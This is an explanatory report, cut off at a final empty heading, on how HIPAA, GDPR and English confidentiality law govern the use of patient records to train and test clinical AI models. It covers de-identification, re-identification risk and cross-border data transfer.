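# How health data access rules shaped which clinical AI systems were built and validated

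## The legal routes from a patient's record to a tested model

Clinical AI is software that uses patient data to help diagnose, predict or treat illness. Developers build most of it by running a program on thousands or millions of past records to find patterns linking what doctors knew at the time to what happened next. They then test the resulting model on data from other patients. The records are usually electronic health records (EHRs), the digital files of patients' diagnoses, tests, treatments and notes.

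Hospitals create patient records to care for people and to get paid for it. Training software on those records is a secondary use, meaning a use other than the care of the patient described, and the law sets conditions on it. The main laws are the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) in the United States and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, in the European Union. Neither contains a separate route for training a model. Developers have to fit their work into categories that legislators wrote for treatment, billing, audits and medical research. They also have to persuade the data holder, the hospital, insurer or registry that has the records, to grant access.

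In a hypothetical case, a woman enters an American hospital with pneumonia and two days later develops sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital wants a model that predicts sepsis some hours ahead, and her record could help train it.

### Collection: who and what HIPAA covers

Whether HIPAA applies to health information depends on which organisation holds it. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which wrote HIPAA's Privacy Rule, lists three kinds of "covered entity": health plans, clearinghouses that convert billing data between formats, and health care providers who send standard transactions, such as insurance claims, electronically. A business associate is a contractor, such as a data analysis firm, that handles patient information on a covered entity's behalf, and a written contract must require it to safeguard that information. Protected health information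 (PHI) is health information that one of these organisations holds and that identifies the patient, or reasonably could. Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* that institutions differ in practice over what they count as PHI.

A hospital may use a patient's record, or share it with a specialist, without her written permission for treatment, payment and "health care operations" (running the hospital, including checks on quality). For most purposes other than treatment, though, the minimum necessary standard requires the hospital to make reasonable efforts to use, request and disclose only as much protected health information as the purpose needs. The current regulation, *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal rules),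 forbids using an entire medical record unless the hospital can specifically justify using all of it. That can be hard to justify for machine learning, because a developer often can't tell beforehand which of several thousand variables will predict anything. But the standard does not apply when the patient has signed an authorization, and for research under a waiver the hospital may reasonably rely on the review board's documentation.

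According to HHS, the Privacy Rule requires a covered entity to disclose PHI in only two cases: to patients who ask for their own, and to HHS during an investigation or enforcement action. A hospital may make or refuse every other disclosure described in this section. So when a researcher whose paperwork is in order gets no data, HIPAA may have had little to do with it. Even if the hospital cites HIPAA, the reason could be a real legal bar, its lawyers' caution, or its commercial plans.

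### Training: the ways to obtain the record

To train the sepsis model, someone must put the woman's record to work outside her own care. Who that someone is changes the answer.

If a hospital's own analysts build a model to improve care on its wards, the work can count as health care operations, for which HIPAA requires neither the patient's consent nor an outside board's approval. The hospital can also bring in a software company to do this work as a business associate. The company may pool protected health information from several client hospitals, but only for analyses that relate to those hospitals' operations, not for its own purposes. The law firm Morgan Lewis warned in June 2026 that this permission to aggregate data may not cover broader AI development, and that sharing a vendor does not by itself authorize broad secondary use. A company that wants to use a patient's record to build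 a product it will sell elsewhere needs another legal route.

The hospital could ask the patient for permission to use her record. The authorization she signs has to specify the information, who discloses and receives it, when the permission expires and how she can revoke it. HHS's *Research* guidance explains that permission for research may have no end date, and that the hospital may combine it with the consent form for joining a study. This works well for a clinical trial with a few hundred volunteers, but mostly not for a model that needs, say, 200,000 past admissions, since many of those patients will have moved or died.

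Hence the waiver. An institutional review board (IRB), the committee that vets research on people, or a privacy board with a narrower remit, can set the authorization requirement aside. The research provision in the eCFR has three criteria:

- The use poses no more than minimal risk to privacy. At the least, this takes a plan to protect identifiers, a plan to destroy them as early as the research allows, and written assurances against reuse.
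- The researchers could not practicably do the work without the waiver.
- They could not practicably do it without the PHI.

Under the third criterion, a developer who could manage with de-identified records should not get identifiable ones. The source of funding makes no difference, so a company's study can qualify as readily as a university's. The process can also be quick, because the chair of a privacy board can approve the waiver alone when the privacy risk is minimal.

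Two smaller provisions supplement the waiver. A researcher may review records to prepare a study, for example to check whether the hospital has enough sepsis cases, provided that no PHI leaves the hospital. Research on dead patients' records requires only the researcher's assurances and, if the hospital asks, proof of death. These records are of limited use on their own because a model cannot learn to predict who survives sepsis from data that includes no survivors.

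HIPAA does not require the board's approval for a hospital to share a limited data set. This is PHI without names, street addresses, record numbers and other direct identifiers, but it may keep dates, town, state and zip code. The developer of a sepsis model needs the dates to confirm that an abnormal blood test came before the diagnosis. The recipient must sign a data use agreement, which sets out who may use the data and for what, and forbids any attempt to identify or contact the patients. A small advantage for the hospital is that limited data sets are exempt from the account patients can demand of research disclosures made under a waiver in the previous six years.

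Finally, HIPAA doesn't apply to de-identified data, so it doesn't limit who receives the records or why, although contracts and other laws still may. To de-identify the records, the hospital can either have an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small, or remove eighteen listed kinds of identifier and have no actual knowledge that the remainder could identify anyone. eCFR's *§ 164.501 Definitions* counts creating de-identified data as a health care operation, so the hospital doesn't need the woman's permission to do it. This is the most attractive route for a company that wants to build and sell a product, if the model still works without the information removed.

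### Testing: at home, then elsewhere

Developers normally hold back some of the records and test the model on those. The woman's record may be among them, and the permission that covered training usually covers this internal test too. Developers report the same few performance measures in nearly every such test.

Suppose the held-back part contains 1,000 patients, of whom 50 developed sepsis. The developer sets an alarm threshold, and the model flags 40 of the 50 along with 95 of the 950 who never had sepsis. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients whom the model flags, here 40/50, or 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct, here 40/135, or about 30%. The AUC (area under the curve) doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the share of all pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without in which the model gives the sepsis patient the higher score. There are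 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs, so if the model ranks 41,800 of them correctly, the AUC is 0.88. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1.0.

At a hospital where sepsis is rarer, with 10 cases in 1,000 patients, the model's predictive value would fall even if its sensitivity and its one-in-ten rate of false alarms among the other patients stayed the same. It would catch 8 cases and raise 99 false alarms, for a predictive value of 8 out of 107, or about 7%. The AUC could still be 0.88. Nurses would be answering thirteen or fourteen alarms for each real case, and they could not have learned this from the first hospital's data. The model may also rank patients less accurately at the new hospital, because the laboratory, coding habits and patients differ.

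External validation means testing a model on patients from a place or period that played no part in building it. Independent evaluation means testing by people who neither built nor sell the model. Either can easily happen without the other. A vendor that tests its own product at a new hospital has done external validation, but not independent evaluation. Academics who retest the product on the records used to train it are independent, but their test is not external.

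External validation at another hospital uses records that the first hospital's permissions don't cover. The second hospital can run the model on its own records, either as part of its health care operations or as research. It can also send records to the developer with patient authorization, under a waiver, as a limited data set or after de-identification. The operations route is much narrower when records leave the hospital. HHS allows one covered entity to disclose PHI for another's quality checks only if both have, or have had, a relationship with the patient and the information concerns that relationship. Two hospitals in different states will share few patients, so they can't simply swap files under this route to test each other's models.

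### Monitoring, and why a quality check is not a study

Once the model is in use, it processes new patients' records as part of their treatment. Staff can compare its alarms with what happened to the patients as part of health care operations. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software as a medical device, the hospital may also disclose PHI to the manufacturer for post-marketing surveillance without the patients' authorization.

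HIPAA can treat the same analysis of the same records differently depending on its purpose. When a hospital's head of quality pulls six months of alarms to decide whether to switch the model off, the work counts as health care operations and needs nobody's signature. A professor of medicine who runs the same query to publish a paper on whether such models work is doing research, which HIPAA defines as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", and must use one of the research routes.

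When the Privacy Rule was new, several commenters asked for a sharper line between quality work and research. HHS declined in 2000, answering that the issue was "largely one of intent". It justified treating the two differently on the grounds that patients expect hospitals to use their records to check the quality of care, while many people had written to object that they did not expect research without their authorization. A project confined to one hospital can still be research, since knowledge can be generalizable even if it applies only to the population that the hospital serves. The wording remains ambiguous, because quality work counts as an operation as long as generalizable knowledge is not its *primary* purpose, whereas a project becomes research if its design *contributes* to such knowledge at all, and a fair number of real projects must fit both descriptions.

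HHS advised that if the head of quality finds something striking and decides to publish after all, the hospital should document the change of purpose as evidence that the original work did not need a waiver under HIPAA. The Common Rule, the separate federal regulation that protects human subjects in most federally funded research, was stricter, because HHS's research protection office wanted review by an institutional review board (IRB) as soon as an activity became research. A later revision of the rule exempted some secondary research on records whose use HIPAA already governs. Under Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 12-1*, which interprets the Common Rule's definition of research loosely, quality work needs no IRB approval even when its findings prove generalizable "after the fact", as long as nobody designed it to produce generalizable findings.

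So a hospital that plans from the start to publish its test takes on paperwork it could avoid by keeping the result internal. This gives hospitals a reason to test privately, though probably a small one, since a review board can approve a low-risk waiver quickly. The extra paperwork cannot by itself explain why a hospital never published.

### The same record under GDPR

If the woman were treated at a hospital in Lyon instead, GDPR would apply to her personal data no matter who held it. Personal data means any information about a person who could be identified, directly or indirectly. It includes pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the name, but not anonymous data. The hospital, a university and a software company would each need lawful grounds for what they do with her record, unless one of them only processes it on another's instructions.

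Under the GDPR, using a patient's health data requires both a legal basis under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9, as PANELFIT, a European project on data protection in research, explains. The Article 6 basis can be consent, a contract, a legal obligation, vital interests, a task in the public interest, or legitimate interests weighed against the patient's own. Article 9 forbids the use of health data unless one of its exceptions applies. To treat a patient, a public hospital would usually rely on the public-interest task and the exception for health care. For training a model, the realistic exceptions are the patient's explicit consent and scientific research.

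The research exception in *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data* must rest on EU or national law, so a developer has to point to a statute to use it. Countries can also add their own conditions for health data. A study across three countries may therefore rely on consent in the first and a research statute in the second, and have no clear legal basis in the third.

Where a basis exists, the research provisions are fairly permissive. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), a consultation draft from the board of European data protection regulators, accept that research can include technological development and privately funded work, so long as it is genuinely scientific. Further use for research is presumed compatible with the purpose for which the hospital first collected the data. The two grounds are still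 required, though the original legal basis will often still apply. Article 89 also requires safeguards. According to the EDPB, researchers should use anonymous data where possible, pseudonymised data if not, and directly identifying data only where strictly necessary. Ethical oversight or a secure computing environment may also be needed.

Research ethics may require the woman's informed consent to take part in a study even when the hospital relies on a legal basis other than consent under GDPR. The EDPB (2021) treats that ethical consent as a possible safeguard under Article 89, so her signature on a study form does not show which legal basis the hospital is using.

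A second hospital that validates the model needs its own two legal grounds. Routine monitoring is not research, so it must rely on a different exception, such as the one for managing health services or, where a law provides for it, the one for the quality and safety of care and of medical devices. Europe therefore has a rough counterpart to the American distinction between a quality check and a study.

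In England, a project must comply with both the UK's version of GDPR, kept after the country left the EU, and a much older duty of confidentiality. Judges developed this duty, which binds anyone who receives information in confidence. A project can have a valid basis under GDPR and still breach it. Doctors caring for a patient can rely on her implied consent to share her record among themselves, but a developer outside the care team cannot. To receive confidential patient information, the developer needs her consent, a legal requirement to disclose, an overriding public interest, or support under section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006, which lets ministers make regulations that lift the duty for defined medical purposes. For research, the Health Research Authority grants that support on the advice of a Confidentiality Advisory Group.

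HIPAA, GDPR and section 251 all leave the data holder free to refuse, whichever of these routes a developer takes:

| Route | What the developer receives | Who decides, besides the data holder | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA: treatment and operations | PHI, as hospital staff or business associate | Nobody | Use of the PHI for its own products; studies that aim mainly at general knowledge |
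| HIPAA: authorization | The PHI that the form describes | Each patient | Patients who refuse or never reply |
| HIPAA: waiver | The PHI that the study needs | IRB or privacy board | Free reuse; identifiers, once the study can spare them |
| HIPAA: limited data set | Records with dates, town and zip code | Nobody, under HIPAA | Direct identifiers; contact with patients; uses outside the agreement |
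| HIPAA: de-identification | Records outside HIPAA | An expert, under one of the two tests | Identity; under the removal test, exact dates and most geography |
| GDPR: explicit consent | Personal data within the consent | Each patient | Patients who refuse, never reply or withdraw |
| GDPR: research exception | Usually pseudonymised data | Legislators, and any ethics or other body that national law names | Uses that are not genuine research; uniform terms across countries |
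| England: section 251 support | Confidential patient information for a defined purpose | Health Research Authority, for research | Uses beyond the approved purpose |

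## What HIPAA de-identification removes from the record

De-identification can remove information that developers need to train or test a model. How much it removes depends on which of HIPAA's two methods the hospital uses. Safe Harbor requires removing eighteen listed types of identifier, while Expert Determination requires an expert to find that the risk of identification is very small.

### Safe Harbor, line by line

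Most of the eighteen types of identifier removed are of no use to a clinical model. These include names, phone and fax numbers, email and web addresses, fingerprints and other biometric identifiers, and the numbers of medical records, insurance plans, bank accounts, licences, vehicles and devices. But dates, places, advanced age and images of faces carry medical information.

Under the HIPAA rule, reprinted in UC Davis Health's *Individual Identifiers*, a hospital de-identifying a record can keep only the year of a birth, admission, discharge or death. It must remove the exact age of any patient over 89, along with any year that would reveal it. It must also remove any location smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a ZIP code. OHSU's *Patient identifiers from HIPAA Administrative Simplification* (2018) states that the hospital can keep those digits only if the area sharing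 them has more than 20,000 people, and must otherwise replace them with 000. The hospital must remove the same information about the patient's relatives, employers and household members.

Suppose the woman with sepsis is 91, and her discharge note (invented here in full) has eight lines.

| Discharge note | After Safe Harbor | What the hospital removed |
|---|---|---|
| Margaret Doyle, record number 4471902 | (blank) | Name, medical record number |
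| Female, 91, born 3 March 1932 | Female, 90 or older | Exact age, and the birth year that reveals it |
| Lives in Harrow Falls, ZIP 12399, with her daughter Anne | Lives in ZIP area 123 with her daughter | Town, last two digits, a relative's name |
| Arrived 14 January 2024 with pneumonia | Arrived 2024 with pneumonia | Day and month |
| Developed sepsis 16 January 2024; lactate 4.1 | Developed sepsis 2024; lactate 4.1 | Day and month; the blood result stays |
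| Has a pacemaker, serial number PM-88213 | Has a pacemaker | Device number |
| First woman mayor of Harrow Falls; grows prize dahlias | Grows prize dahlias | A unique characteristic |
| Went home 29 January 2024; call Anne on 555-0142 | Went home 2024 | Day and month, name, phone number |

The cleaned note no longer shows that sepsis began two days after she arrived, which is what the model has to predict. A hospital can keep this information by calculating the interval before it deletes the dates, since "day 2" is not a date. It may also attach a random code that lets it find her record again, for instance to add a later readmission. According to Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, regulators meant Safe Harbor to be a simple method that takes little judgment. It still takes some, because someone has to notice that the line about the mayor falls under the eighteenth type, a catch-all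 for any other unique identifying feature. The dahlias don't fall under any of the eighteen types.

### Expert Determination and the matching risk

HIPAA does not set a numerical threshold for a "very small" risk of re-identification. Johnson explains in *De-identification of Protected Health Information* that the expert sets the threshold for each dataset, taking into account what other information a recipient could combine it with and how capable that recipient is.

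A common first step in estimating re-identification risk is to count the records that share the same traits. Suppose a hospital releases records with each patient's five-year age band, sex and town, and an attacker knows that a neighbour, a woman of 72, is among the patients. If 20 records describe women aged 70 to 74 from her town, the attacker can only guess and has a 1 in 20 chance of picking hers. In general, a patient who shares these traits with k−1 others in the release faces a matching risk of 1/k.

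Patients in small groups are easier to re-identify. If only 4 records describe men aged 85 to 89 from some village, each man has a 25% risk of being re-identified. The expert might merge the village with its neighbours and widen the age band until the group has 24 men, which lowers the risk to about 4%. If the developer also wants the month of admission, the group splits into an average of two men per month, and the risk rises to 50%. The developer can therefore have the month or the village, but probably not both.

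It also matters whose risk the expert measures. In a group of k patients, each faces a risk of 1/k, so an attacker who tries to match every record will on average get one right per group. With 10,000 records in 400 groups, that is 400 correct matches, or 4% of the records. But a patient alone in a group faces a risk of 100%, and HIPAA doesn't specify whether the expert should use the average risk or the highest.

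The formula can overstate or understate the risk. If the attacker doesn't know whether the neighbour went to this hospital, a matching record could belong to any of the 300 women her age in town, and the risk falls to 1 in 300. If the attacker knows about her pacemaker, the group shrinks and the risk rises. And if all 20 women in the group had sepsis, the attacker learns her diagnosis without picking out her record.

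### What a model, or its test, loses

Safe Harbor removes months from dates but keeps the year, so a developer can't train a sepsis model to account for winter influenza or check whether false alarms rise in winter. The loss is probably greater in testing, because a model's accuracy can drift as hospitals change their laboratory equipment, treatments and coding habits. A developer can still train on data from 2018 to 2021 and test on data from 2022. But if the hospital switched to a new lactate test in May 2022, the result for that year combines the months before and after the switch, which makes a sharp fall in accuracy look mild.

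Date shifting hides when events happened but keeps their order. MIMIC, a set of records from a Boston hospital that many researchers train models on, moves all of a patient's dates into the future by the same random number of days. With a shift of 40,000 days, the woman in the example would arrive on 21 July 2133, develop sepsis on 23 July and go home on 5 August. Because the intervals don't change, a developer can test whether a model predicts sepsis six hours ahead, or death within 30 days.

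Because each patient's dates are shifted by a different amount, two patients who both appear in July 2133 may have been in hospital years apart. Researchers therefore cannot use the shifted dates to study an outbreak, a crowded ward or the week a new protocol began. The shifts in MIMIC-III still roughly preserve the season and the day of the week, and MIMIC-IV gives a three-year band for when each patient's care took place. Researchers can train a model on an early band and test it on a late one, but they cannot detect a change that falls within a band.

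Geographic detail is harder to replace. A three-digit ZIP area can hold hundreds of thousands of people, rich and poor, so a tester can't check whether the model misses more sepsis cases in the poorest districts. The hospital could record each district's income band before deleting the full ZIP code, but it would have to plan for that in advance, and the next researcher may need data on air pollution or distance to the hospital instead.

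The rule on age, which groups everyone 90 or older into one category, has little effect on most models. It matters for a model meant for geriatric wards, because testers can't tell whether its accuracy declines with age within that group.

Safe Harbor requires the removal of full-face photographs and comparable images, so it can't be used for a model that recognises genetic syndromes from facial features or one that grades rosacea across the cheeks. Its list of identifiers doesn't include images of skin elsewhere on the body, so a close-up of a mole on a forearm can stay unless something in the picture, such as a distinctive tattoo, identifies the patient.

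HIPAA allows developers to get some of this information in other ways. A developer who needs true dates and towns can request a limited data set and sign a data use agreement. Limited data sets still exclude full-face photographs, so a developer who needs those has to use Expert Determination, the patient's authorization or a waiver. When a published model lacks information about season or neighbourhood, HIPAA may have made that data harder to get, but someone also chose the easier option of working without it.

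### Codes, notes and scans

Diagnosis codes, laboratory results and prescriptions are stored in labelled columns. A programmer who knows which column holds the birth date can delete it from a million records with one command. The remaining risk of re-identification comes mostly from rare combinations of codes, and the 1/k calculation can measure that risk.

Names can appear anywhere in free text, and "Parkinson" may refer to a patient, a doctor or a disease. Prakash, Attias and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Performance of Radiology Report De-identification with Large-Scale Training*, trained a language model to find identifiers in radiology reports. They tested it on 1,023 reports from the University of Pennsylvania, in which radiologists had marked 6,386 identifying tokens (words or pieces of words). The model found 97.4% of them and missed about 166. Of the tokens it flagged, 97.2%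 were identifiers, so it removed little else.

The model caught every record number and phone number and 98.3% of date tokens, but only 92.1% of patient-name tokens and 85.2% of hospital-name tokens. On reports from Stanford, which also supplied its training data, the overall detection rate rounds to 100%. Dates and record numbers make up nearly all the identifiers in those reports, so the overall rate can be that high even though the model missed about 22 of the 106 tokens in patients' names, the identifier patients would mind most.

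Prakash and colleagues also compared their model, which found 96% of the identifiers, with commercial tools from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which found 74% to 80%. The real gap is likely smaller, because the researchers treated their own model's labels as the correct answers. To protect patients, they ran the comparison on reports in which their model had already found the identifiers and replaced them with fake ones. If a commercial tool caught a name that their model had missed, it was scored as an error.

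Replacing the names that de-identification software finds with realistic invented ones helps protect patients whose names it misses, because a reader who sees "Laura Johnson" can't tell whether the name is invented or real. Radiology reports are short and formulaic, so they are probably easier to de-identify than discharge notes that discuss a patient's family and job.

Scans hold identifiers in several places. The file's header stores the name, dates and record number in labelled fields, which software can clear or shift. Some machines, especially ultrasound scanners, also print text into the image itself. *From Redaction to Restoration* (Kline, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2026) reviews tools for removing this text. Two older tools had reported success rates of 65% and 89.2%. A recent system that combines a text detector with a large language model found about 96% of the individual identifiers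 and flagged 99.9% of the cases containing any.

The anatomy in a scan can identify people too. *Re-identification Risk of Medical Imaging-Based Deep Learning Models* (Lee, 2025) cites studies that reconstructed faces from CT scans of the head and matched supposedly anonymous chest X-rays to patients. Matching an X-ray reveals a patient's name only if another source, such as a second X-ray, is linked to that name, so it is a more limited threat than a name left in the corner of the image.

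Removing identifying details from a scan can damage it for later analysis. A black box over the text changes the pixels around it, and a model may learn from the box. If only the portable scanners used in intensive care print text in the top left corner, the model could link a box there with severe illness. Kline and colleagues cite an evaluation in which removing the face from head and neck CT scans made software worse at outlining organs near the missing region. They also warn that a model trained on faceless scans learns from images unlike any it will process in a clinic.

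Their own remedy is to delete the text and have an image generator fill the gap with plausible tissue. They built it with 29,876 images on which they had printed fictitious patient details. The filled-in image looks natural, and a model can no longer use the box as a clue. But the new tissue is a guess, and if the text covered a small lesion, the generator cannot restore it.

### The New York University attack on scrubbed notes

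Even after every listed identifier is removed, a clinical note can still contain other details about the patient. In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined how much those details reveal. They ran 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a large New York hospital system, through Philter, a widely used program for removing identifiers, and then tried to re-identify the patients from the remaining text.

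Researchers first trained a language model to guess six facts from each de-identified note: the patient's sex, borough, type of insurance and whether they lived in a rich or poor area, plus the year and month of the note. They used BERT, a 2018 model that is tiny by current standards, and tested it on a tenth of the patients, about 17,000, whose notes were held out of training. The model identified sex with over 99.7% accuracy. It did better than chance on all six facts, even when trained on only 1,000 notes.

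The model could predict a patient's borough largely from details that de-identification left in the notes. Its AUC was 0.83 with the full notes and 0.78 with the identifiers removed, where 0.5 is guessing, so de-identification removed only about a seventh of the model's advantage over guessing. With the diagnosis alone, the AUC was 0.59.

In the second step, the attacker looks up everyone in a patient database who fits the guessed facts and picks one at random. The chance of success is

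P(match) = P(the true patient is in the group) × 1/(size of the group),

which is the 1/k risk again, multiplied by the chance that the guesses were right. If the groups contained the true patient 20% of the time and had 59 members, the result would be 0.34%. That was in fact the highest rate Jiang and colleagues reached with any setting, about 37 times the 0.0091% they got by always guessing the commonest answers. In a dataset the size of MIMIC-IV it would come to some 170 patients.

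The researchers had advantages that an outsider would lack. They trained on the hospital's own notes, labeled with the true answers, and assumed access to a database of all its patients. Two of the six facts were the year and month of the note, which they used in place of a birth date. A public voter list has birth dates but doesn't show when anyone saw a doctor. The notes also came from one health system with three locations, so the model may have partly learned each location's writing habits. Some of the signal could also come from identifiers that Philter missed, which would be a failure of the software more than of the rule.

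Other simplifications made the attack weaker than it could be. It picked at random from the group, whereas an attacker with a modern AI agent could compare a note's hobbies and family details with social media. The researchers therefore regard 0.34% as conservative. They also apply it to 278 million urban Americans and estimate that over 800,000 people are exposed, but this would require attackers to hold notes and matching databases for all 278 million.

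A reasonable reply is that showing linkage is possible in theory does not show that it has harmed anyone. The researchers simulated the attacker with their hospital's permission, and no stranger learned anything about a patient. Even at the best setting, more than 99.6% of the picks were wrong, and a real attacker would have no list of answers to show which ones were right. Thieves can also steal records with the names still on them, as they have in several large breaches, which is a much easier way to get someone's diagnosis.

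The reply is a good answer to the claim that scrubbed notes are exposing patients now, but it is weaker as reassurance because this kind of harm is hard to observe. A patient whose insurer or employer worked out his diagnosis from a purchased dataset would probably never find out how. Attacks also get easier as models improve, and a hospital can't recall notes it has already sold.

The study shows that a hospital can follow Safe Harbor and still not know how large its patients' risk of being identified is. Under HHS guidance, knowing about such studies does not by itself give a hospital "actual knowledge" that its own data could identify someone. A hospital may therefore legally continue releasing scrubbed notes under Safe Harbor, although the study may lead it to withhold them.

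### The Health Information Privacy Reform Act

A bill in Congress would make Safe Harbor insufficient for some data. Senator Bill Cassidy introduced the *Health Information Privacy Reform Act* (2025) in November 2025, mainly to protect health information that HIPAA doesn't cover, such as data from apps and wearable devices. The Senate's health committee voted 22–0 for a rewritten version, the *Health Information Privacy Reform Act* (2026), on 30 July 2026, and Cassidy reported it to the full Senate on 4 August.

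The original HIPRA bill called for HHS guidance on how the minimum necessary standard applies to data for AI. The Senate rewrite would require binding regulations within a year of enactment. The reported clause covers information used to "train, develop, validate, modify, or operate" a model (Budhraja, *The Senate Rewrote HIPRA*, 2026). HHS would write the rules with the FDA and the federal office for health information technology. According to Alston & Bird's *HIPRA Advances Out of Senate HELP Committee* (2026), HHS would have to review them at least every three years.

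These rules could matter a good deal to developers who work with identifiable records. Under the bill, HHS could let developers train on a broad set of variables and require a narrow set afterwards, or it could require them to justify each variable from the start.

The original bill called for national de-identification standards at least equal to HIPAA's, which would still have allowed Safe Harbor. The revised bill requires at least Expert Determination, as Alston & Bird report, so removing Safe Harbor's eighteen identifiers would no longer be enough on its own. It also bans re-identification, with civil penalties, which HIPAA does not do for recipients outside its scope.

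The bill's effect on hospitals is less clear. Gary Hsuanyu Liu, writing for Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center in *A New Bill Would Extend Health Privacy Law to Your Phone*, concludes that it would change nothing for hospitals. That is consistent with the de-identification standard, which the original bill aimed at information held by companies outside HIPAA, so hospitals could presumably keep using Safe Harbor. But it conflicts with the AI clause, because the wording Budhraja quotes explicitly names protected health information. The new rules would therefore also cover a hospital that trains a model on its own patients' records.

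Neither chamber has passed the bill, and it will lapse unless both do so before this Congress ends in early January 2027. IFEBP's *Health Information Privacy Reform Act*, a tracking page from a foundation for employee benefit plans, lists the bill's placement on the Senate calendar on 4 August as the last action. Cassidy won't be in the next Senate to reintroduce it. His posts, collected on Votewiser's *Bill Cassidy LA Republican Senator*, include congratulations on 3 November to Louisiana's senator-elect, who takes over his seat.

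## Why GDPR treats coded records as personal data, and what that did to joint projects

A record can pass HIPAA's test for de-identification and still be personal data in Europe. Suppose a hospital in Boston and a hospital in Lyon each prepare records of 5,000 sepsis admissions for a software developer. Both remove the eighteen Safe Harbor identifiers, replace dates with intervals such as "sepsis on day 2", and give every patient a random code. Each hospital keeps its key, a list that matches codes to names, and never shares it with the developer.

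The Boston file is de-identified, so HIPAA no longer applies to it. HIPAA allows such a file to carry a code for each patient as long as the hospital doesn't derive the code from information about the patient and keeps the key to itself. The Lyon file is only pseudonymised, because someone at the hospital can use the code to find the patient, so GDPR still applies to it, at least in the hospital's hands. *BRIDGE pilot study* (Hou, Bisson and colleagues, 2026), from a project on health data exchange between Europe and the United States, lists this among the differences that complicate such exchanges. It adds that the EU rarely accepts American anonymisation techniques as good enough.

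### Whose means of identification count

Under GDPR, data is personal if the organisation that holds it, or someone else, could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. Cost, time and available technology all affect that likelihood, and a theoretical possibility of identification is not enough.

Destroying the key might not make the Lyon file anonymous. The hospital would still have the original charts, and a lactate of 4.1 on day 2 and a few other results would probably match only one. The developer has no charts, so it could not match records this way. For years, though, many regulators and hospitals treated a coded file as personal data for everyone as long as a key existed somewhere.

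The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), known as *EDPS v SRB*, concerns banking rather than medicine. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte.

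The EDPS agreed with them. The General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, partly annulled his decision. Mondaq's *EDPS v SRB CJEU's contextual approach to pseudonymised data* explains that the court judged the question from the recipient's point of view, and that Deloitte had no realistic or lawful means of identifying anyone.

On 4 September 2025 the Court of Justice set that ruling aside and sent the case back, but it accepted part of the lower court's reasoning. It agreed that coded data is not personal data in every case and for every person. Depending on the circumstances, coding can prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, and the data is then not personal for that recipient. The SRB's duty to inform people did not depend on whether Deloitte could identify them, because the duty arose when the SRB collected the comments, and the SRB knew who had written them. The case concerned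 the regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that GDPR has identical definitions.

Applied to the sepsis file, the two laws now give these results:

| Who holds the coded file | Under HIPAA | Under GDPR, since *EDPS v SRB* |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital, with the key | De-identified, though the key and the charts are still PHI | Personal data |
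| A developer with no realistic way to identify anyone | De-identified | Probably not personal data for the developer |
| A developer that also hosts the hospital's named records | Not de-identified, if the hospital knows the developer could match the two | Personal data |

The judgment therefore helps the developer more than the hospital. The Lyon hospital still needs its two legal grounds for sharing the file, and it must normally inform patients of who will receive their data. The developer may have no duties under GDPR, but only if it is in fact unable to identify anyone. A table of blood results might meet that condition, but discharge notes might not, given how much the New York University researchers' model could infer from scrubbed ones.

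### A study in three countries, with an American partner

Suppose an American university wants to test its sepsis model on coded records from hospitals in Lyon, Munich and Helsinki. The hospitals may rely on three different legal grounds, and an ethics committee in each country reviews the plan. Lalova-Spinks, De Sutter and Valcke (2022), in *Challenges related to data protection in clinical research*, note that in many countries these committees also check compliance with GDPR, although data protection law gives them no specific role in this. Each hospital's lawyers then review the contract. If the Munich hospital insists on dropping a variable, the university must either drop it everywhere or test the model on different inputs in different cities.

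This affects a lot of research. Over two-thirds of clinical trials in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) have sites in more than one country, according to *Trial by name, trial by nature* by the law firm Bristows.

Sending the records to the United States requires a further legal step. *Computing patient data in the cloud* explains that GDPR has no specific exception for research data that leaves the EU. Usually, either the European Commission has found that the destination protects data adequately, or the parties sign standard contractual clauses, which are terms the Commission has approved. In limited cases, the patient's explicit consent can also permit the transfer.

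The United States has had an adequacy finding three times and lost it twice. The Court of Justice struck down the first arrangement, Safe Harbor (unrelated to HIPAA's safe harbor), in October 2015. On 16 July 2020, in a case about Facebook known as *Schrems II*, it struck down the second, Privacy Shield, because of American surveillance law. Hallinan, Bernier and colleagues warned in *International transfers of personal data for health research following Schrems II* (2021) that the decision could significantly affect health research too. Standard clauses remained valid, but anyone using them now had to assess the recipient country's law case by case.

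The current arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, dates from July 2023. Companies can join it, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, and many universities cannot, because it covers only organisations under two American regulators. The standard clauses don't suit them well either. The Royal Irish Academy's *European academy networks call for urgent solution to health data transfer barriers* reports that some foreign institutions cannot sign the required contracts because of conflicting laws in their own countries. Those institutions can neither copy the records nor remotely access records that stay in Europe.

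Research on rare diseases suffers most from this, since no single country has enough patients. *Remove obstacles to sharing health data with researchers* (Bentzen, Castro and colleagues) calls international sharing of pseudonymised data essential for studying these diseases.

Hou and colleagues found no practical guide to lawfully exchanging health data between the EU and the United States, so they wrote one with 30 steps. Most of the 56 people who completed their survey had experience in health data exchange. Of the 56, 38 wanted to change the order of the ten preparatory steps, which suggests that even specialists have no settled routine.

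### What researchers report

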